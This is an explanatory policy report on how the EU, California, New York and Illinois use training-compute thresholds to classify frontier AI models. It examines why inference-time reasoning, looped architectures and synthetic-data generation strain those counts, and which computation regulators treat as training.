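# Compute thresholds in AI law and models that gain ability from inference compute

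## What a compute threshold measures and why inference complicates it

A compute threshold is a legal test that classifies AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If training exceeds a fixed number of operations, the developer takes on extra duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier AI. Legislators set these thresholds when the surest way to make a model more capable was a bigger training run. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's abilities with computation that doesn't increase its size. Some of that computation happens after training, when customers use the model.

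### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme, called the architecture, for combining them with input text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe training as iterative, with the model's parameters changing step by step as it processes a large amount of data. Some architectures, especially "mixture-of-experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one piece of text, and only these active parameters matter when counting arithmetic operations.

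A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In OpenAI's models, one token is about 0.75 words, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. To produce a token, the computer passes data through the model's layers, multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a pass takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter.

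Training takes more computation per token than use because the forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Together they take six FLOP per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward, so total training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count.

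FLOP here means a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Heim and Koessler* give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. Real training runs reach only an estimated 20 to 60 percent of a chip's peak speed, according to the JRC study. At 40 percent, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 A100s for about thirteen weeks.

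Developers spend these operations in stages. The first, and usually the largest so far, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of broad data. Post-training then uses smaller, more targeted methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Finally, the model is deployed for people to use. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) separates two uses of it. Inference at deployment serves a request and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. During training, developers also use inference to produce data or attempts on which they then train a model, which changes that model's parameters.

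### Scaling laws

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token during pre-training. Across many models, it falls smoothly as compute rises, provided the parameters and data grow too. The JRC study reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower losses.

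Error falls slowly as compute increases. Toby Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If that rate is constant, a tenfold increase in compute, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, cuts the error by about 11 percent.

Small drops in loss have nonetheless come with large gains in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 OpenAI post, reports the losses of the company's own models. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 have brought what the company calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to OpenAI, nobody could have predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. A regulator who knows the size of a training run can therefore estimate the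 model's loss fairly well but its abilities only roughly. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk because every link from compute to loss to capability to risk is imperfect. There is also no guarantee that the scaling laws will continue to hold.

Compute thresholds also assume a fixed training method, but methods change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record for the evaluation organisation METR and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in compute along a fixed scaling curve would not produce this acceleration. Either OpenAI's spending on pre-training jumped, or each operation now reduces loss more than it did. To the extent that each operation is more effective, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today is more capable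 than the one legislators had in mind.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Erben and colleagues list four properties of training compute that favour its use by regulators. Their study came out after the AI Act and does not state the Commission's position, but these are the standard arguments for the measure, and Heim and Koessler made much the same case in 2024.

Training compute is useful as a threshold mainly because it tracks capability. Developers can also calculate it before training begins, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas testing a model's abilities requires a finished model. Firms make this calculation anyway, because the chips cost millions of dollars.

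Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a declared total without seeing the architecture or the training data. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold keeps the regulatory burden on organisations that can afford it. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip rental would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments. University laboratories seldom spend close to either amount.

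Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is also hard to game, because with a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts the compute also cuts the capability. By contrast, a company could train a model to do badly on a benchmark without making it less capable. Inference weakens this advantage of training compute the most, because the argument assumes that a model's ability is fixed by the time training ends. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that developers could move some of their spending from training to inference and obtain an equally capable system with less training compute.

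None of these writers wants the threshold to be the final judgment on a model. Heim and Koessler describe it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study and leaves the choice of safeguards to tests of the model itself. A filter can tolerate some errors. If a harmless model lands above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. If a dangerous model lands below it, nobody may examine the model at all, unless the regulator has another way to bring it under review. Extra computation that isn't counted leads to this second, more serious kind of error.

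### Two decouplings

Discussions of "compute that adds no parameters" often run together two developments that have different consequences for the law.

A looped model passes its data through the same block of layers several times, so running the block twice doubles the block's operations but leaves the parameter count unchanged. A law that classified models by parameter count would treat a looped model the same as an otherwise identical single-pass model. A law that counts FLOP can distinguish them, because the extra passes during training count as operations. Erben and colleagues note that a count based on hardware (number of chips, peak speed, hours, and share of peak achieved) captures the compute used by any technique, as long as the developer controls the machines. However, the shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token assumes that each active parameter is used once per token, which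 is false for a looped model. A developer who applies the formula without correction will report too low a number, perhaps in good faith, even though the rule itself covers the extra operations.

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model without changing it, by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem fifty times and keeping the best attempt, or running it for hours as an agent with tools. None of this adds to the training total, and correcting the formula would not help, because the computation happens after the period the law measures. *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the result the "threshold decoupling gap", meaning that a developer can combine a training run below the threshold with enough inference to reach frontier-level capabilities. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold,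 the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them addresses inference.

In Ord's example, a 10²⁴-FLOP model uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like a 10²⁷-FLOP model. Its performance would then match that of a model above both the European and Californian thresholds, while its official training total stayed below them. Ord cautions that current techniques often reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models with more training compute scored higher on public benchmarks at every inference budget. Training compute therefore still determines much of what a model can do, but a given training total now corresponds to a range of ability, and the user's inference budget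 determines where in that range an answer falls.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pre-training loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so its operations can count toward a training compute threshold, but the operations used for longer reasoning when someone runs the model do not.

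Erben and colleagues defend leaving deployment out because, in their view, these techniques are applied downstream and so fall outside a threshold aimed at model developers. This fits an open model that other firms download and run themselves, but it fits less well when the developer also runs the service and decides how long the model may reason. The study does count inference that a developer builds into training, so the same kind of operation can be counted or not depending on whether a model learns from the result.

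A looped model's loops count toward the total when they run during training, but not when they run at deployment, because the total excludes all deployment inference.

### One answer beside one training run

A worked example gives the proportions. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and let it write 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words, most of which could be reasoning that the user never reads. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the cost is

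2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 100,000 = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A training run at the European threshold uses 10²⁵ FLOP, 500 million times as much as this one very long answer. The two-FLOP rule somewhat understates the answer's compute because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and which grows with the length of the text. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the training run would still use 50 million times as much. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations, which is 1/200 of the long answer's compute.

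Across a whole customer base, inference can use as much compute as training. A million of these long answers use 0.2 percent as much compute as the training run, 50 million use a tenth as much, and 500 million use the same amount. A service with 100 million users would reach 500 million after five long answers each. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the total compute used for inference in widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

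Adding all this inference to the training total would not repair the threshold, because deployment compute in bulk mostly reflects a model's popularity. Ten million people asking for recipes use a great deal of compute, and none of it makes the model better at any single task. Ability rises with the compute spent on one problem, which is tiny compared with a training run. In Ord's example of a model that climbs three orders of magnitude, the multiplier is 10,000. Ten thousand times the compute of an ordinary reply is 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the European threshold, so compute per task can matter a great deal for capability and still barely register in any total.

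A regulator or compliance officer assessing a particular model then needs to know whether the rules would count the extra computation, and whether the resulting total still indicates what the model can do.

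## Which thresholds apply and what each one triggers

A developer that offers a large model in both Europe and the United States has to check its training compute against three main thresholds. In the European Union, 10²³ FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose, and 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that it carries systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European and Californian rules already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

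The 10²⁵ threshold is in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act. The 10²³ threshold appears only in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the part of the Act it enforces.

The American laws share most of their text. Their common definition of a "frontier model" comes from California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York repeated the definition in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the amended version of its RAISE Act. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315).

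| Rule | Threshold and wording | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Training compute above 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text; an "indicative criterion" | Providers that place such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | Duties since 2 August 2025; models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027; fines since 2 August 2026 |
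| EU, systemic risk | Cumulative training compute "greater than 10²⁵" FLOP; a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | Providers of such models | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission within two weeks, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports to the state on internal use | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
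| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same two tiers | As in New York, with a yearly disclosure statement. Large: also a yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

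Commentators sometimes confuse the two European thresholds. Mondaq, a legal news service, gives the systemic-risk threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, as the threshold for a general-purpose model. A compliance officer relying on that summary would wrongly conclude that the provider of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP had no duties in Europe.

### Two tiers of developer in the states

The state laws apply to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains one using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

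Under SB 53, the revenue figure only determines which tier a covered company falls into, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, treats it as a condition for coverage. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. It does not need to publish a safety framework, which explains how a company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks.

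The main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment lowered New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million and replaced its compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test.

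A developer can become subject to these laws before it finishes training a model. California and New York cover a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Its definition doesn't mention intent, so it is less clear when an unfinished training run first counts.

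Illinois also phases in its duties. Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, and frameworks and audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no later date for transparency reports and incident reports, so those duties begin when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European line for general-purpose models

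The Commission set the 10²³ threshold at roughly the compute that developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage before the articles, treats a billion parameters as a sign of general ability. The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

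Paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows exceptions on both sides of the 10²³ FLOP threshold. A system that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because it performs one narrow task. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This exception could cover a small model that gets its range from looping or long reasoning. The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

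Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model also counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. If the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too. A company that buys access to a model and lets it reason for longer has used no training compute, so it does not meet the test however much inference compute it uses.

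### A presumption in Europe, a definition in the states

The European and American thresholds have different legal effects. Under the AI Act, the legal question is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission assumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, but the provider can try to prove otherwise (a rebuttable presumption).

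The three states include the compute total in their definition of a frontier model, and evidence about a model's abilities does not affect whether it qualifies. A foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model even if its developer can show that it is harmless. Tests showing that a model is dangerous do not make it a frontier model if it was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

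A European provider that wants to contest the presumption submits its arguments with its notification. Providers should estimate their cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. They report the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because any further training it does on the same model adds to the total.

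The provider then bears the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, number of parameters, training methods, expected tool use and expected context length. It does not specify how much inference compute to use for the benchmarks. A provider could therefore present scores from short answers even if customers will let the model reason for hours, and the Commission would need to ask how much inference compute was used for each score.

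The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model with high-impact capabilities from the systemic-risk category, although the provider can count them towards its duty to reduce risk. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. Filing arguments against the classification does not suspend them, and they end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments.

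A provider whose rebuttal succeeds must still notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. It would arguably have to do so if its rebuttal relied on scores from short answers and it later sold the model with much longer reasoning.

Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, its standard also rises over time. A model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP was closer to the frontier in 2025 than a model of the same size is today. The European Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a provider just above it has a stronger case now than in 2025. The states' definition is fixed, and every foundation model above 10²⁶ operations remains covered until a legislature changes the number.

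The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, and the Commission may take their adherence to it into account when it sets a fine.

### How the EU can cover a model below the line

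Article 51(1) gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk, and neither requires 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption is one way to establish this, but the European Commission reads the Act to mean that a model qualifies as soon as it has those capabilities. In principle, a provider that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore owe the full set of duties if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

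In practice, the Commission might never hear of a model with high-impact capabilities that falls below the compute threshold. Unless it adopts further benchmarks, a provider has to notify the Commission only after crossing that threshold or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider below the threshold has to recognise that its model qualifies, and it has an obvious interest in not doing so.

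Point (b) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those under point (a), using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

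Inference compute is not on the list. But the benchmark criterion also covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the Commission can judge a model as people run it. This is the clearest existing way for a European regulator to cover a model that gets its ability from extended reasoning.

Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can still designate its model, but the duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

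The weakness of designation is that someone has to notice the model first. The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but it gained the power to demand information and run its own evaluations only on 2 August 2026.

### No such route in the states

None of the three state laws lets an official extend its requirements to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be at 8 percent of that threshold, so its developer would have no duties for it in California, New York or Illinois, even if the European Commission had designated it.

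California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53, writing that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Under an earlier draft, the attorney general would have sent the legislature a proposal for addressing the risk if less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, seemed capable of creating substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this clause to the EU's power of designation, but the draft barred the attorney general from adding any developer without a new law. The legislature dropped the clause.

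Two provisions cover models below the threshold, though neither subjects them to the main duties. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. California's whistleblower rules also refer to risks from any foundation model, so they protect an employee responsible for assessing safety risks at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models. Those rules do not apply at a company that has never trained or started training a frontier model.

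The 10²⁶ figure predates these laws. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, archived as AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used it as a threshold for certain obligations. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, but state bills continued to use the figure. California's SB 1047 would have covered models above 10²⁶ operations that also cost at least $100 million in compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no way to designate smaller models.

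### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the 10²³ threshold, and the one-third rule for modified models, by revising its guidelines. To change the 10²⁵ threshold, it must adopt a delegated act under Article 51(3), which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) also lets it add benchmarks and indicators to keep the thresholds current, for instance when algorithms improve. The Commission could therefore try to add an indicator of what a model can do with extended reasoning, without waiting for a new law.

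In the United States, only state legislatures can change the 10²⁶ figure, because it is part of each statute. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and send its recommendations to the legislature. It accepted public comments for the first review until June 2026.

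SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can work out before training if a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where this fits the purposes of the Act. Training compute does well on the first three criteria, for the same reasons legislators chose it, while a test of what a model can do after long reasoning does badly on them. The department may recommend a capability test, but the criteria favour keeping compute.

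In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will report each year from 1 January 2028 and may recommend updates to the law. The New York State Senate text also lets the office write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The rulemaking provision does not mention the definitions, so the office probably could not use it to lower the threshold. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will recommend updates. It must consult the attorney general and produce its first report by 1 January 2029.

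The federal government could also displace the state thresholds. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considers cumbersome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. None of this has suspended the three laws, and a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is not yet law.

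### The federal order without a FLOP figure

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" but sets no compute threshold for it. According to CSIS, the administration grew more concerned about frontier models after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

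The order gave the Treasury 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the level at which a model belongs in the category (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The director of the NSA designates each model after consulting other officials. Developers of designated models may then voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days.

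A test of this kind could catch a model that the state laws miss, such as one trained with 10²⁵ operations that can break into well-defended systems after reasoning for a day. The NSA's test doesn't depend on training compute. The benchmark would reveal that ability only if the testers allow enough inference, and the public can't check this because the process is classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's published criteria. A developer can calculate its position under the AI Act or SB 53 before it starts training, but not whether the NSA will designate its model. Designation also brings no mandatory duties, and a test of cyber capabilities doesn't cover models that are dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

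## Deciding which computation counts as training

The European and state laws all depend on the total number of operations used in training, so a developer's decision about which operations count can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs and another 4 × 10²⁴ having a model generate non-public training data for them. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the European presumption of systemic risk applies. If it doesn't, the total stays below the threshold.

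Most of the official detail on which computation counts as training is in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. California's SB 53 covers the question in one sentence. Experts who studied it for the JRC proposed a general method that only partly overlaps with the Commission's.

### Two counts in the European guidelines

The European Commission defines training compute differently for its two thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, a provider adds up only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To find out whether a model carries systemic risk, the provider works out the cumulative amount of compute used to train it, which is a wider count. A provider near 10²³ FLOP therefore has less to add up than one near 10²⁵. (The guidelines' cross-references place this definition in paragraph 115, but some copies number it 118, so "Annex A.1" is the safer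 citation.)

The wider count is based on recital 111 of the AI Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

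Under the annex, if a model learns from synthetic data that the public can't access, the provider counts the forward passes that produced the data, including data it threw away. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If a provider merges or averages the parameters of several models, or starts training from existing parameters, it also counts the compute that trained those parameters.

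Providers may leave out:

- compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws;
- compute that helped only through lessons people learned, such as exploratory research, or synthetic-data experiments that failed and whose results the provider discarded;
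- the training of parent models used in distillation, a method in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", or parent;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of a pass, to save memory.

The Commission describes these as examples and warns that the list may change.

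The guidelines do not bind courts, so a provider fighting a fine could argue from the article and the recital that the Commission counted too much computation. Few providers will want to test this, because the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026. This is probably a slip, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, but providers should check for a newer version before they file an estimate.

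### Inclusion by default

Erben and colleagues recommended an "inclusionary-by-default" approach, in which every component of training counts unless a clear criterion excludes it. They reasoned that nobody can predict the next training method, so regulators would have to keep rewriting any list of counted techniques. In doubtful cases, they proposed counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

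The test has been tried on Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from a pool of models, had another model grade them, paired useful answers with less useful ones, and trained Tülu to prefer the useful ones. The test excludes the compute that produced these graded pairs, because another developer could train a different model on them. The developers also needed the probability that their own starting model assigned to each answer. The compute used to calculate those probabilities counts, because they are useless for any other model.

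The counted operations for Tülu came to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the original model. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking for operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The Commission offers no such exemption, but it accepts an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent.

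The bigger difference concerns synthetic data. Erben and colleagues ask whether another developer could reuse the data, while the Commission asks whether the public can access it. If a company's model generated a private library of mathematics problems once and the company has since used it to train five other models, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate the library, and the Commission would include it. A provider preparing a notification should follow the Commission's guidelines where the two conflict.

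### A test and ten cases

Together, the Commission's rules and the JRC questions give a provider a sequence of checks for deciding whether any block of computation belongs in the cumulative count.

1. Did it belong to a pass that changed the model's parameters? Count it, whatever the method.
2. Did it produce data, answers or scores from which the model then learned? Count it, with the rejected output, unless the data are public.
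3. Did it improve the model's abilities in some other way? Count it, unless one of the Commission's exclusions applies.
4. Did it only produce an answer for a user? Leave it out, but keep a record of any output that might later become training data.

SB 53 is less specific about which computation counts. According to the statutory text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the total includes "the original training run" and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The text contains no list of exclusions and no reference to synthetic data.

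| Computation | EU cumulative count (10²⁵) | SB 53 (10²⁶) | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | EU: "all compute that contributed"; SB 53: "reinforcement learning" |
| Synthetic data from the same or another model | Counted if private, not counted if public | Unclear | EU: "including discarded data"; SB 53: only "computing for the original training run" |
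| Distillation | Student's training counted; teacher's training not counted | Student's training counted; teacher's unclear | EU: "parent model(s) used in distillation"; SB 53: "preceding foundation model" |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not counted | Not counted | EU: "purely diagnostic processes"; SB 53: "trained using" |
| Failed runs | Not counted, unless the provider reuses the parameters | Not counted | EU: "lessons learnt by humans"; SB 53: "the original training run" |
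| Long reasoning for a user | Not counted | Not counted | EU: "prior to deployment"; SB 53: "trained using" |
| Many parallel attempts for a user | Not counted | Not counted | Same |
| Extra loops at deployment | Not counted | Not counted | Same |
| Parameter updates while the model is in use | Unclear | Unclear | EU: "parameter updates" against "prior to deployment"; SB 53: "material modifications" |
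| Fine-tuning by another company | Not counted for the original provider; the company becomes a provider above one third | Unclear | EU: "greater than a third"; SB 53: "the developer applies" |

### Attempts made during training

Annex A.1 refers to reinforcement learning only through its exclusion for reward models. The conclusion that compute used to generate attempts counts as training rests on the general rule and on the treatment of private synthetic data, since an attempt is material that the model wrote and then learned from. A provider could object that generating an attempt is inference, which changes no parameters.

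Erben and colleagues used AlphaGo Zero to show what happens if regulators accept that objection. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and surpassed every earlier Go program. For each position, its neural network predicted promising moves, then Monte Carlo tree search explored how the game might continue and chose a better move. The developers trained the network on that choice. The improved network played the next games, so the search had better predictions to start from.

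The search, which is inference, took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, and training on the move took about 10¹¹. A regulator who counted only the passes that changed parameters would record about 0.2 percent of the total. At that ratio, a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²² FLOP of parameter updates would have used nearly 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP altogether, but counting only the updates would place it below even the lower European threshold.

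One reason to include the search is that leaving it out would omit a large amount of computation. Erben and colleagues rely on a different reason. The positions came from the network's own play at a particular moment and would be much less useful for training a different network. The developers could not have replaced them with a standard dataset. The search and the update were both steps in one learning process, and without the search the network would have had nothing better than its own guesses to learn from.

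When language models learn from their own attempts, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is usually less extreme. At two FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, generation makes up a quarter of the total if a developer trains once on every attempt. The share rises if the developer discards most attempts. It also matters more as developers use more compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

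A provider may leave out the compute used to train the reward model, but the Commission did not exclude the compute used to run it. Because the reward model's scores feed directly into the parameter updates, the compute used to produce them counts under the general rule.

### Can anyone trace synthetic data?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the draft guidelines' requirement to track compute spent on synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute behind the portion they do include is technically infeasible.

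The Commission kept the requirement but has providers count the discarded data too, so they don't have to separate it out. They need only the total number of tokens generated and the size of the model that generated them. Developers who generate the data on their own machines would normally have both figures, and the 30 percent margin allows a rough estimate. The Commission would also have struggled to drop the requirement, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation as part of the cumulative total.

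If a developer generates ten candidate texts for each one it keeps, it spends 20 FLOP per active parameter on generation for every token that reaches training, and six on training with that token. Leaving generation out would omit more than three quarters of this computation.

The objection is stronger when the data come from someone else. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a set of graded answers whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. A company that buys a private dataset can't check which models wrote it or how many drafts the seller rejected. The annex makes no exception for bought data, so the buyer would have to guess and document its assumptions. Erben and colleagues conclude that regulators should not count reusable synthetic data, partly so that companies would be treated the same whether they write their data or buy it.

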